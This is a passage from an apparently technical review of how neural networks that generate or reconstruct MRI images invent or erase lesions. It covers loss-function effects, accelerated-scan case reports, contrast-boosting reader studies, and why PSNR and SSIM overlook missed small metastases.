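CycleGAN removed tumours when the T1 training images contained none and added them when every T1 image had one. Some of the added tumours were hard to spot. In sample images from both types of GAN, the tumour grew as the share of training images with tumours rose, even in slices that the classifier always labelled correctly. The model trained on absolute error could convert healthy slices even when all its training slices contained tumours, probably because those slices also included healthy tissue.

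Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly, at least without proper tools for checking the conversion. They did not object to using the images as extra training data for other software.

The experiment confirms the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often a carefully built clinical model invents a tumour. The scans were simulated, the classifier was wrong on one slice in five, and the researchers call their most striking pictures a caricature. Their conditional GAN was trained with only the adversarial loss, without the voxel-by-voxel comparison that pix2pix adds. A full pix2pix model might have behaved more like the model trained on absolute error, which was the least affected of the three.

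Later work has treated the problem as a flaw in the training goal. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) calls it semantics flipping and argues that generated images should not match the target collection when the source and target collections differ in content. Common quality scores share this flaw because they measure the statistical distance between the generated and target images, so a model that flips content to reduce that distance gets a better score.

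*Bridging Day and Night* (2026) addresses the same problem in networks that convert daytime street photographs to night, where an invented object can be as small as a single car headlight. Ordinary discriminators judge the overall style of an image, so they reinforce details that are common in night scenes even when the daytime photograph lacks them. The proposed discriminator has a second output that marks invented objects, and training penalizes the generator for adding objects where the annotations show none. A version for brain MRI would need experts to mark the lesions in the training images, and it would protect only against the kinds of lesion they had marked.

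### What paired training leaves undetermined

Paired training does not force such a shift, because the input and target images contain the same share of tumours. The discriminator also receives the input, so it can learn that a tumour in the T1 image should accompany a tumour in the FLAIR image. This works only for features that the input reveals. Granstedt and colleagues point out that conditioning on an input does not prevent hallucinations in features unrelated to it.

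In the group of 100 patients with indistinguishable non-contrast images, 30 have an enhancing lesion. A generator that samples outputs in proportion to their frequency also produces 30 images with a lesion, but on average only 9 of those patients have one. The paired discriminator cannot detect these errors, because 30% of both the genuine and the generated pairs with this input contain a lesion.

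The voxel-by-voxel term instead favours the most common answer, because that gives the lowest absolute error. In this group, that answer is no lesion. If 70 of the 100 patients had a lesion, the term would favour showing one in all 100, and 30 patients would have a false finding. A network trained mainly on scans from a tumour centre, where enhancement is common, could therefore add lesions to images of patients from a general hospital, even without the discriminator's influence.

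Making images realistic also reduces their accuracy. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Regev Cohen, 2024) proves that networks which restore degraded images with perfect realism have at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Squared error doubles in the same way in the 100 patients. If a lesion at full brightness is 1 and normal tissue is 0, putting a faint spot of brightness 0.3 in every patient's image gives an average squared error of 0.21, while putting sharp lesions in a random 30% of the images gives 0.42. The faint spot is more accurate, but a discriminator would reject it because no acquired image looks like that.

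Another cause of invented structures is a network that performs too well on its training images. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) explains this for images computed from incomplete measurements. Let $A$ stand for the measurement, $x$ for a healthy brain and $x+d$ for the same brain with a small lesion $d$, and suppose that the lesion hardly affects the measurement:

$$A(x+d) \approx Ax$$

If a healthy patient and a patient with a lesion give almost identical measurements, a network that reproduces both brains accurately must turn nearly the same input into very different images. A little noise in the healthy patient's data is then enough to make the network draw the lesion, and noise in the other patient's data can make it disappear. Excellent results on cases that the measurement barely distinguishes are therefore a warning sign, because the network must be relying on tiny differences in the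 input. The same reasoning should apply to sequence conversion, where the acquired images are the measurement and the missing sequence shows the lesion.

### Invented findings in accelerated scans

The best clinical evidence comes from a related use of neural networks, reconstructing images from accelerated MR scans. An MR scanner records raw data called k-space, which describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. An accelerated scan saves time by collecting only part of these data, and a network compensates for the rest. Such a network has some measurements of the image it must produce, unlike a network that generates a missing sequence. If the reconstruction network still invents findings, there is little reason to expect sequence conversion to be more reliable.

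*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with right hip pain. Radiologists in Bern injected contrast agent into the joint and scanned it twice. The conventional scan took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The accelerated scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds, and Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial Siemens program, reconstructed the images. The reconstructed images showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur.

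The false finding ran continuously from at least image 5 to image 15 of the series. Radiologists normally take continuity across neighbouring images as a sign that a finding is real, so this standard check would have supported the error. An orthopaedic surgeon had referred the patient, and a report of damaged cartilage could have affected the treatment. However, the case report covers only one hip and treats the conventional images as correct without confirmation from surgery. The accelerated images also had finer resolution, so it remains possible that they showed something the conventional images missed.

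*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of the same program on brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of the accelerated sequences were at least as good as the standard ones. However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained artefacts that the standard images did not, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. Most radiologists would not mistake every such artefact for disease, so 84.8% is not a hallucination rate. But in two patients, the FLAIR images showed false signal in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for a lesion. The radiologists could rule out a lesion because they had other sequences of the same patients, including high-resolution 3D images. Replacing some of those sequences with synthetic ones would give radiologists fewer chances to catch such errors.

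The second fastMRI challenge was a public contest in reconstructing accelerated scans. Its organisers found hallucinations in the output of many of the best-performing models, according to the review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*.

Nobody knows how often image generators add false structures to scans in routine practice. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction published between 1995 and 2026. Of the 80 that used generative methods, 31 (39%) reported hallucination or instability as a failure, compared with 15% for older acceleration methods and 12% for motion correction. Only nine of the 80 had radiologists assess the images. Among 17 studies of networks that learn without fully sampled reference scans, eight reported such failures and none involved radiologists. Mai and colleagues took these figures mostly from titles and abstracts,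 so they treat them as minimums. The figures reflect what researchers mention and test, and the review does not estimate how many patients receive an image with a false finding.

Radiologists who use the products are less worried. Haller and colleagues (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, count both invented and vanished lesions as hallucinations and consider them probably rare at the acceleration levels recommended for patients. They note that compressed sensing, an earlier way of reconstructing images from incomplete data, caused similar fears and is now standard. But they say few studies have investigated the question. Of 93 studies of certified products, most on scanner manufacturers' own tools, only 27 clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. They had asked the vendors for these studies, so the list may favour the products.

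Whatever the true rate of added structures in accelerated scans, it is a poor guide to the rate in synthetic images. Commercial products typically make a scan two to four times faster, so the scanner still collects a substantial part of the raw data for each image. When a synthetic image replaces a sequence that the scanner did not run, there is no raw data for that sequence.

### Remedies in training

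One group of remedies ties the output to the measurements. A reconstructed image $\hat{X}$ splits into two parts,

$$\hat{X} = A^{+}A\hat{X} + (I-A^{+}A)\hat{X}$$

where $A$ turns an image into the raw data that the scanner recorded, $A^{+}$ works back from those data to an image, and $I$ leaves an image unchanged. The part with $A^{+}A$ is what the scanner measured. The rest lies in the null space, the set of image features that leave no trace in the recorded data. In the null-space shuttle method, the network may change only this unmeasured part, so it cannot contradict the measurements. It also cannot remove noise from them, which is why other methods use softer constraints that allow small deviations. Granstedt and colleagues consider it unknown whether that compromise is worthwhile for many kinds of medical imaging.

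Such constraints cannot prevent invented structures in the null space. Developers often check a reconstruction by calculating the raw data it implies and comparing them with the recorded data. Mai and colleagues show that an invented vessel in the null space leaves this comparison exactly unchanged, and that the null space grows as the scan becomes faster. For a sequence that was never run, the scanner recorded no raw data, so the constraint has nothing to act on. Contrast boosting keeps some protection because the low-dose image measures enhancement.

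Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method whose images are realistic and consistent with the measurements cannot add a false detail larger than a certain bound, the worst-case kernel size. This bound depends on how much two realistic images can differ while fitting the same measurements, and researchers can estimate it without knowing the true image. The bound is useful only if it is small. If a realistic brain with a tumour and another without it both fit the data, a method can invent a tumour without exceeding the bound. Iagaru and colleagues tested their methods on accelerated MRI, satellite images and handwritten digits, but not on conversion between MRI sequences.

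Adding noise to the data during training makes a network more stable, so that small changes in the input no longer cause large changes in the output. It also lowers performance, and Iagaru and colleagues show that any method that is too stable will transfer small false details. Such a method produces almost the same image for two patients whose inputs differ by less than the noise. If only one of them has a small lesion, at least one of the two images is wrong.

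For image generators, Granstedt and colleagues mention AmbientGAN, which adds a model of the imaging system to the GAN so that training accounts for how the scanner measures. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) identifies a mismatch between training and clinical images as a key cause of hallucinations and recommends training on data from more scanners, protocols and patient groups. More data can correct a network that has misjudged how often a lesion accompanies certain input images, but the network still cannot distinguish between patients whose inputs are identical.

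Anatomy-aware losses give errors inside lesions more weight during training. A tumour occupies a small part of the image, so a network can lose most of the tumour's structure and still have a low average error. In *Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison*, Cai, Wei and Zhou (2026) address this with two auxiliary networks trained in advance on real scans. One classifies small patches as enhancing tumour, non-enhancing tumour, swelling or normal tissue. The other learns how these regions fit together by filling in masked tumour regions. While the generator trains, both networks process the synthetic and acquired images, and the generator's loss increases when their outputs for the two images differ.

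The researchers considered a simpler design that required the classifier's results for the synthetic image to match the experts' tumour outlines. They rejected it because some sequences show parts of a tumour only faintly, and the generator might have learned to exaggerate them. Comparing the synthetic image with the acquired one avoids that particular exaggeration.

Cai and colleagues report better image scores than earlier methods, and software that outlines tumours also worked better on their images. The method needs paired scans and expert tumour outlines for training, but not when a hospital uses it. The tests don't show how it behaves in people without a tumour, because the collections consist of tumour patients, and the researchers chose 20 slices from each patient that showed a good part of both brain and tumour. Such a test cannot detect a false tumour in a healthy brain, which Cohen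 and colleagues' results give a reason to look for. The training losses also give special weight only to the kinds of tissue that the experts outlined, so they do not specifically train the network to reproduce a stroke or an inflamed optic nerve correctly.

Granstedt and colleagues reviewed most of these approaches and concluded that "none of them prevent hallucinations from occurring". They regard the risk as intrinsic to neural networks and warn that attempts to reduce it may worsen performance. The risk can also grow when one program feeds another, for example when software measures a tumour on a synthetic image, because their errors can compound even if each program seems safe alone. They think such devices can be useful without being perfect if they improve on current care, but they want developers to measure how hallucinations affect tasks such as detecting or measuring disease, using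 images from patients whose true diagnosis is known from follow-up.

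## How lesions fade or disappear in synthetic images

A missing lesion can be harder to notice than an invented one because the tissue looks normal and gives a radiologist no reason to look again. A metastasis that nobody sees may go untreated while others nearby receive radiation. Generators lose lesions for several reasons, including the mathematics of the training loss, which affects even a perfectly trained network. Some research tools also remove lesions on purpose.

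### Why the training loss favours normal tissue

When several target images fit the same input, training a network with squared error drives each voxel towards the mean of its possible values, and training with absolute error drives it towards the median. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) explains this using the example of estimating room temperature from several unreliable readings. The single number with the smallest total squared deviation from the readings is their mean, and the one with the smallest total absolute deviation is their median. Training a network amounts to solving the same problem for every input.

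In the group of 100 patients with indistinguishable non-contrast images, 30 have an enhancing lesion. Take one voxel where the lesion would be, and let its brightness be 1 if the lesion enhances and 0 if the tissue is normal. If the network puts out $z$, the expected errors are

$$\text{squared} = 0.3(1-z)^2 + 0.7z^2, \qquad \text{absolute} = 0.3(1-z) + 0.7z$$

| What the network shows in all 100 patients | Squared error | Absolute error |
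|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue ($z=0$) | 0.30 | **0.30** |
| Smudge at 30% brightness ($z=0.3$) | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| Lesion at full brightness ($z=1$) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. A network trained on squared error therefore gives every patient a faint smudge, while one trained on absolute error gives every patient normal tissue and misses all 30 lesions. Training longer or using a larger network does not help, because each output already minimizes its loss.

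The smudge gets brighter as enhancement becomes more likely, but its brightness is the chance of a lesion multiplied by how bright that lesion would be. A spot at 30% of the brightness of a strongly enhancing tumour could mean a 30% chance of such a tumour, or a tumour that is certainly there but enhances weakly. A radiologist would naturally read it as the second.

A network trained with absolute error gives no such hint, because it predicts the median. It shows normal tissue when the chance of enhancement is 49% and a full lesion when the chance is 51%. Lehtinen and colleagues used this property to train a network to remove random text from photographs without clean photographs as targets. At any one pixel the original colour was more common than the text, so the median was the original colour and the text vanished. Training with squared error left a tint of the text's average colour. In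 sequence conversion, absolute error makes a lesion disappear in the same way if fewer than half of the patients with the same input have it.

A lesion can disappear from a synthetic image if its exact position is uncertain, even when the input makes its presence certain. Suppose a lesion is 2 mm wide and its centre is equally likely to be anywhere within 3 mm of its expected position, in either direction along a line. No point on that line has more than a one-in-three chance of lying inside the lesion, so a model trained to minimise absolute error produces normal tissue at every point. With the same uncertainty, a lesion 20 mm wide always covers the middle 14 mm, and only its edges are uncertain. Small lesions are therefore more likely to disappear than large ones, even at the same contrast.

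Imperfect alignment of the training images adds uncertainty about where structures lie. Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026), in *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*, studied networks that generate CT images from MR or cone-beam CT scans, using data from 1,784 patients at six centres. The input and target scans came from different sessions, and the alignment software left small shifts of whole structures. These shifts blur boundaries in the output, and a bigger network cannot remove the blur because the uncertainty is in the targets. Sequences from one brain examination should line up much better than an MR and a CT scan, but patients also move between sequences, and a 2 mm shift matters when the lesion is 3 mm across.

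### Adding a discriminator or a heavier penalty

A discriminator discourages the smudge, but its adversarial loss conflicts with absolute error. *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation* (2019) shows that the two losses are very unlikely to have the same best output on natural data such as images. A generator trained on both, like pix2pix, has to compromise between them. Changing their relative weight changes how many of the 100 patients get a lesion in their image, but it does not help the generator determine which of them should have one. A diffusion model also draws sharp lesions, and averaging several of its outputs for the same patient reduces the error but brings the smudge back.

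Another remedy is to make missed enhancement cost more than false enhancement. *MIRAGE* (2026), a method for virtual contrast in the breast, includes an asymmetric term of this kind in its training loss, together with terms that reward a correct outline of the lesion. The effect of the weighting is easy to calculate. If a miss costs $w$ times as much as a false lesion, the absolute error for a lesion of probability $p$ becomes

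$$w\,p\,(1-z) + (1-p)\,z$$

and the best output switches from normal tissue to a full lesion when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+w)$. With $w=3$ the switch comes at 25% instead of 50%. All 100 patients in the example would then have a lesion in their synthetic image, which is correct for 30 and false for 70. Weighting is a choice about which error to make, and developers should state the weight they chose.

*Lesion-Gated Hybrid Synthesis for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* (2026) describes a method in which one network estimates from the pre-contrast image where a lesion is likely. A network trained for accuracy generates the enhancement in those regions, and an adversarial network generates realistic texture elsewhere. This limits the adversarial network's influence on tumours, but the method treats any lesion the first network misses as background.

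### Rare, small and compressed

Whether a lesion appears in a synthetic image depends on how common it was among the training patients as well as on the input. Suppose that a certain appearance on T1 and FLAIR occurs in 80% of patients with a particular enhancing tumour and in 2% of patients without it. If 1% of the training patients have the tumour, a patient with that appearance has a 29% chance of having it, and a network trained to minimise absolute error produces normal tissue. If 20% have it, the chance is 91%, and the same patient's synthetic image shows a tumour. A network trained on ordinary referrals will therefore tend to lose rare tumours, and one trained at a tumour centre will tend to add common ones.

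Small lesions also contribute very little to the loss. With voxels 1 mm wide, a metastasis 5 mm across fills about 65 of the roughly 1.3 million voxels in the brain, or one in 20,000. Erasing it raises the average absolute error by only 0.00005 of the lesion's brightness. Because real networks have limited capacity and training time, a slight improvement in the rest of the brain outweighs the error from erasing a metastasis. In theory, a network of unlimited capacity would avoid this trade-off by getting each voxel right independently of the others. *Lesion-DDPM* (2026) describes the same imbalance for the lesions of multiple sclerosis, which are small, scattered and irregular.

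*Lesion-Aware Adaptive Fourier Neural Operator for CT-to-PSMA PET Synthesis in Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes a correction for models that generate PET images showing where prostate cancer has spread. Its loss sums the tracer activity in each lesion separately, so that a large lesion does not outweigh a small one. Developers of brain models could do the same with enhancement, provided that experts have outlined every small lesion in the training scans.

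Many diffusion models lose detail at an earlier step, when they compress the image to save computing time. An encoder network turns the scan into a much smaller set of numbers, the generator works on those, and a decoder expands the result to full size. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) compresses a brain volume of 128 × 160 × 128 voxels to 16 × 20 × 16 positions with three numbers at each, a reduction of about 170 times. That leaves one position for every 512 voxels, which is an 8 mm cube if the voxels are 1 mm wide, and a 5 mm metastasis can fit inside it. The compressed version still reproduced the scans closely overall, but according to the paper, the accuracy of this step sets an upper limit for everything that follows.

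*An efficient 3D latent diffusion model for T1-contrast enhanced MRI generation* (Eidex, Safari and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to virtual contrast, compressing the T1 and FLAIR images before the generator receives them. By the data processing inequality, the generator cannot recover any information from these images that the compression discards.

Developers may even prefer compression that loses more information. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) compares 27 ways of building a CT generator and 24 ways of building one for chest X-rays. Stronger compression made the reconstructed images less accurate but improved the average realism score, which measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones as a collection. The CT generator with the most accurate compression ranked 22nd of 27 on that score.

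### Erased and invented lesions in the same test

Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, counted both erased and hallucinated lesions on the same brain scans. They started with detailed FLAIR scans of 29 older adults in which an expert had outlined 2,597 bright white-matter spots, 2,016 of them less than 3 mm across. They blurred the scans to imitate slices 3 and 5 mm thick, which hospitals commonly use to save time, and then restored the lost detail with two neural networks and with simple interpolation. Finally, they ran a program that detects such spots on both the original and the restored scans.

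Erased lesions far outnumbered invented ones. With 3 mm slices, the better network lost 24% of the spots that the program had found in the original scans, and with 5 mm slices it lost 38%. Losses were heaviest among the smallest spots. These rates are probably too low, because they leave out spots that the program missed in the original scans, where it found only 44% of those under 3 mm.

The other network also received a sharp T1 scan of the same patient, yet it did no better than interpolation. Khodakarami and colleagues explain that small white-matter spots often have the same brightness as normal tissue on T1, so the extra scan added no information about them. The network also produced more false spots than the other methods and inflated the total lesion volume by 54% at the greater thickness, mostly by enlarging real lesions.

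All three methods still improved detection compared with running the program directly on the thick slices. The thick slices were simulated, which probably made the methods look better than they would on acquired thick slices. The scanner had also, in effect, measured FLAIR in these patients, so the methods had more information to work with than a network that generates FLAIR from other sequences.

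### SynthSR and other tools that paint lesions over

Removing lesions is sometimes the goal. Programs that measure the volume of brain structures generally require healthy-looking tissue and can fail badly on a scan with a large tumour or stroke. Filling the lesion with normal tissue lets them run. *FastSurfer-LIT*, a tool that does this, describes the approach as effective and widely applicable. *RARF* (2026) describes a method for a public competition in which networks fill a masked tumour region with plausible tumour-free tissue.

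SynthSR is the tool most likely to cause confusion, because its output looks like a normal T1 scan of the patient. It comes with FreeSurfer, a free research package, and turns a scan of almost any sequence, orientation and resolution into a T1 image with 1 mm voxels. Iglesias, Billot and colleagues (2023), in *SynthSR*, trained it as follows:

1. They took T1 scans of 20 people, with every brain region labelled, and painted out the few white-matter lesions that these scans contained.
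2. They added lesion shapes from 60 other cases, drawn from collections of scans of people with dementia, strokes and brain tumours, to the label maps.
3. From each map they computed an artificial scan with random brightness for every region, lesions included, and with random resolution and noise.
4. The network received the artificial scan and had to reproduce the clean T1 scan, with absolute error as the main loss.

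The network learned to replace lesions with normal tissue because lesions appeared in its training inputs but never in the targets. It still preserves changes in brain shape. When Iglesias and colleagues gave it FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices from 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 without, hippocampal volume in the synthetic T1 images separated the groups with an AUC of 0.76, against 0.81 for acquired T1 scans. The synthetic images can therefore be a fair guide to shrinkage but useless for finding a tumour.

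Iglesias and colleagues state that SynthSR's images are not meant for clinical diagnosis. They also report a case in which SynthSR replaced a stroke lesion with healthy-looking tissue and added false grey matter inside the neighbouring fluid-filled ventricle. When a user asked on the FreeSurfer mailing list whether the program could save the outlines or volumes of the lesions it had replaced, Iglesias replied that it could not, so the output contains no record of what was removed.

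Iglesias's online manual, *SynthSR*, points users to SuperSynth, a newer program from the same source that does not paint over lesions. SuperSynth generates T1, T2 and FLAIR images and also outlines white-matter lesions, according to FreeSurfer's *SuperSynth* page. The two programs therefore treat lesions in opposite ways, even though their names are similar and their T1 outputs look alike. Anyone who finds a synthetic T1 image in a patient's file needs to know which program made it and, if it was neither of these, whether that program's training targets contained lesions.

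### Reduced-dose contrast and the size of the lesion

Studies of contrast boosting give the clearest figures on how many lesions radiologists miss, because a full-dose scan of the same patient shows what they should have found. Researchers at the Gustave Roussy cancer centre near Paris published an early test in 2021. They trained a network on 107 patients to create a virtual full-dose image from images taken before the contrast injection and after a quarter of the usual dose. They then tested it on 38 other patients, whose full-dose scans showed 91 enhancing lesions. Two radiologists marked every lesion they could see on the virtual images.

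On average they found 83% of the 42 lesions larger than 10 mm, 67% of the 74 larger than 5 mm and 56% of all 91. The groups overlap, and the large lesions hide how poorly the small ones did. Subtracting one group from the next gives

$$\frac{0.67\times 74 - 0.83\times 42}{74-42} \approx 0.46, \qquad \frac{0.56\times 91 - 0.67\times 74}{91-74} \approx 0.08$$

| Lesion size | Lesions | Found on the virtual images |
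|---|---|---|
| Over 10 mm | 42 | 83% |
| 5 to 10 mm | 32 | About 46% |
| 5 mm or less | 17 | Under 15% |

The published percentages are rounded, so the middle figure could be anywhere from 44% to 48% and the last from 3% to 13%. With only 17 lesions in the smallest group, a different set of patients might give a noticeably different result. Radiologists also miss small lesions on full-dose images, so the network did not cause all of the misses.

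The network both missed lesions and added false ones, but false lesions were the smaller problem, at fewer than one for every two patients. The radiologists still preferred the image quality of the virtual images to that of the acquired full-dose ones. The network had removed noise along with the small lesions, which made the images more pleasant to read. Voxel-by-voxel sensitivity was 96.4%, but this figure did not reflect the missed small lesions because large lesions dominate it. A lesion 20 mm across has 64 times the volume of one 5 mm across. The researchers concluded that full-dose injections remain essential for a first diagnosis in patients with brain tumours.

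How much lesions fade depends on the method as well as the dose. *Artificial T1-Weighted Postcontrast Brain MRI* (2025) compares three methods on the same scans from 50 test participants, taken after a fifth of the usual contrast dose. Two readers scored the enhancement of each lesion on a five-point scale. Lesions looked fainter than on the acquired full-dose images with all three methods, by 1.10 and 0.91 points with two earlier methods and by 0.50 with a new one designed to extract the contrast signal. Some of the fading with the earlier methods was therefore avoidable. The new method also produced the fewest false lesions, about one for every 20 participants, but the readers judged its synthetic image fully or mostly interchangeable with the acquired one in only 70 of 100 readings.

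### Boosting a low dose or a full dose

A larger study from five centres, published in 2025, measured how the remaining fading affects the detection of metastases. It scanned 917 participants after a third of the usual dose and again after the full dose. Two neuroradiologists looked for metastases in 40 of them, reading the acquired full-dose images and the synthetic ones four weeks apart. A reference reader with access to all the data had confirmed 97 metastases. Reader 1 found 66.0% of them on the acquired images and 61.9% on the synthetic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reader 2 found 78.4% on the acquired images and 60.8% on the synthetic ones, a difference of 17 metastases that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

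The better reader's count fell more, and on the synthetic images the two readers found about the same number of metastases, 60 and 59. The network may have removed the faint metastases that accounted for the difference between the readers on the acquired images. For metastases of 5 mm or more, there was no significant difference between the two image types. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the images are equivalent, because a study of only 40 participants could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers suggested using the method for less demanding tasks than the search for metastases.

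*Deep Learning-Based Signal Amplification of T1-Weighted Single-Dose Images Improves Metastasis Detection* (2025) appears to show the opposite. A network made full-dose images look like ones taken after a double dose, and all four readers found more metastases on the boosted images. The 30 participants had 91 metastases, which a reference reader confirmed with the help of a true double-dose scan.

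| Dose the scanner measured | Reader | Found on acquired full-dose image | Found on synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Reader 1 | 64 of 97 | 60 of 97 |
| One third | Reader 2 | 76 of 97 | 59 of 97 |
| Full | Neuroradiologist 1 | 62 of 91 | 65 of 91 |
| Full | Neuroradiologist 2 | 62 of 91 | 73 of 91 |
| Full | Fellow | 53 of 91 | 64 of 91 |
| Full | Resident | 56 of 91 | 62 of 91 |

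The increase was statistically significant for every reader except neuroradiologist 1. It came mainly from metastases of 5 mm or less, the size worst affected by a low dose.

The two results are compatible because the networks started from different scans. In the five-centre study, the network had to match the acquired full-dose image from a scan made with a third of the contrast dose. In the other study, the input was the full-dose image, which already contained traces of many small metastases that readers had overlooked, and the network made those traces easier to see. Boosting a scan made with a third of the dose may well improve on the unprocessed low-dose image, but it can't make up for the missing two-thirds of the dose.

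Readers also reported somewhat more false metastases on the boosted full-dose images, though the increase was not significant. Even the best reader missed 18 of the 91 metastases.

*Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* reports a second test that supports the result. The test used a contrast-enhanced sequence that darkens blood vessels so that metastases stand out. Processing the acquired images with a neural network raised the two readers' average sensitivity from 79% to 86% over 281 metastases. Sensitivity rose from 69% to 78% for metastases under 5 mm and did not change significantly for larger ones.

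Hospitals can also get a stronger signal by injecting more contrast agent. CancerNetwork's *Can Delayed Gadopiclenol MRI Improve Brain Metastasis Detection Before SRS?* (2026) describes a study of 156 patients awaiting focused radiation treatment. All had a standard scan after the recommended dose of gadopiclenol and a delayed scan about 13 minutes later, and the trial compared a single with a double dose for the delayed scan. The delayed double dose significantly improved detection of small metastases compared with standard imaging, according to CancerNetwork's *Double-Dose Gadopiclenol Improves Detection of Small Brain Metastases* (2026). A double dose of gadopiclenol contains only as much gadolinium as a standard dose of older agents. For patients who can safely have it, this is a direct alternative to boosting the signal with software, and the added signal comes from their own lesions.

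### Lesions on virtual contrast without an injection

The nearest evidence for the brain comes from Ruffle and colleagues, whose network marked the voxels likely to enhance and did poorly on regions under 0.5 cm³. Recent studies that count lesions on generated images are of the breast, where contrast agent also reveals tumours by making them enhance.

In *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, researchers used a pix2pix network to generate virtual contrast-enhanced breast images from unenhanced ones, then ran a public tumour-detection program on the virtual and acquired contrast-enhanced images from 250 cases. The program found 84% of the malignant lesions on the virtual images and 91% on the acquired ones. The confidence intervals overlap, and the program found two cancers on the virtual images that it missed on the acquired ones. It had been trained only on acquired images, which may have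 lowered its detection rate on the virtual ones.

Human readers also could not see some lesions on synthetic images. *Influence of dominant sequence artifacts on generative AI for virtual contrast-enhancement* compares two networks in 61 cases with a lesion. The three readers could see no lesion on the virtual images in four, four and five of these cases, respectively.

A virtual image is worth reading only if it improves on the images it was generated from. In *Toward Contrast-Free Breast MRI* (2026), a classifier separated patients with and without cancer about equally well on virtual images (AUC 0.866) and on the unenhanced originals (0.865). Averaging the two predictions raised the AUC to 0.901, which the paper attributes to useful information that the unenhanced images do not fully capture. But the virtual images were generated entirely from the unenhanced ones, so the generator more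 likely brought out a pattern that the classifier missed on the unenhanced images. Averaging two imperfect classifiers also often helps in any case. In *Virtual contrast-enhanced maximum intensity projections from high-b-value diffusion-weighted breast MRI*, two radiologists detected cancers about as accurately with the virtual images as with the unenhanced examination alone, and with either one they found fewer cancers than on images taken after a real contrast injection.

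## What image similarity scores show and what they miss

Counting the lesions that a network missed or invented takes expert time, so most studies rely on automatic scores that compare the synthetic image with the reference image. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of networks that generate MR images, in which 84% of the studies reported the structural similarity index measure (SSIM) and 61% the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Both scores are averages over the whole image, and a small lesion occupies very little of it.

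### How PSNR and SSIM work

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference in brightness between the synthetic and the reference image, averaged over all voxels. It then compares this error with the highest brightness in the image, $MAX$:

$$PSNR = 10\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{MAX^2}{MSE}\right)$$

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. At 30 dB the typical error is about 3% of $MAX$, and each further 10 dB divides the MSE by ten.

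SSIM compares the two images window by window, with each window only a few voxels wide. For a reference window $r$ and the synthetic window $s$ in the same place it is the product of two fractions:

$$SSIM = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_r m_s}{C_1 + m_r^2 + m_s^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2\,c_{rs}}{C_2 + v_r + v_s}$$

where $m$ is the mean brightness of a window, $v$ its variance and $c_{rs}$ the covariance of the two windows. The first fraction compares overall brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable in nearly uniform windows. The published score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

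Both formulas depend on choices the researcher makes. MR brightness has no fixed scale, so researchers must choose how to rescale the images and which brightness range to assume. Doubling $MAX$ raises PSNR by 6 dB without changing either image. For SSIM, $C_1$ and $C_2$ grow with the assumed range, and Dohmen and colleagues point out that a range much wider than the actual brightness values pushes the score towards 1 whatever the images look like. One widely used software library defaults to a range of −1 to 1, while another takes the range from the two images. Scores also depend on the area measured. If half of the voxels are black air around the head, which any network reproduces perfectly, including them halves the MSE and raises PSNR by 3 dB.

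To test which faults the scores detect, Dohmen and colleagues took contrast-enhanced T1 images of 100 patients with glioma and damaged them in 11 ways, each at five strengths. According to the summary in *M3-Score* (2026), PSNR and SSIM both underestimated blurring, and PSNR depended strongly on how the researchers had rescaled the images.

PSNR tolerates blur because it is calculated from mean squared error. In the group of 100 patients with indistinguishable inputs, putting a faint smudge in every image scores 3 dB higher than putting sharp lesions in 30 images at random. Showing normal tissue in every image also scores 1.5 dB higher than the random lesions, although it misses all 30 real ones. Scores that compare images voxel by voxel can also be too strict. If the patient moved slightly between two sequences, a correct synthetic image scores lower because its edges don't line up with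 those in the acquired scan.

### What a missed metastasis does to the scores

Take a brain of 1.4 million voxels, each 1 mm wide, with $MAX$ set to 1, and a synthetic image with a PSNR of 30.6 dB. Its MSE is 0.000871. Now suppose that the image also lacks a metastasis 5 mm across. The lesion covers about 65 voxels, and the error in each of them is half the brightness range. The MSE rises by

$$\frac{65\times 0.5^2}{1{,}400{,}000} = 0.0000116$$

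and PSNR falls from 30.60 to 30.54 dB. It would take 19 missed metastases of this size to lower the score by 1 dB. A network could also make up for the loss of one metastasis by reducing its squared error in the rest of the brain by 1.3%.

SSIM hardly changes either. With flat windows 7 voxels wide, the lesion touches at most about 600 of the 1.4 million windows. Even if the local score fell from 1 to 0 in all of them, the average would drop by only 0.0004.

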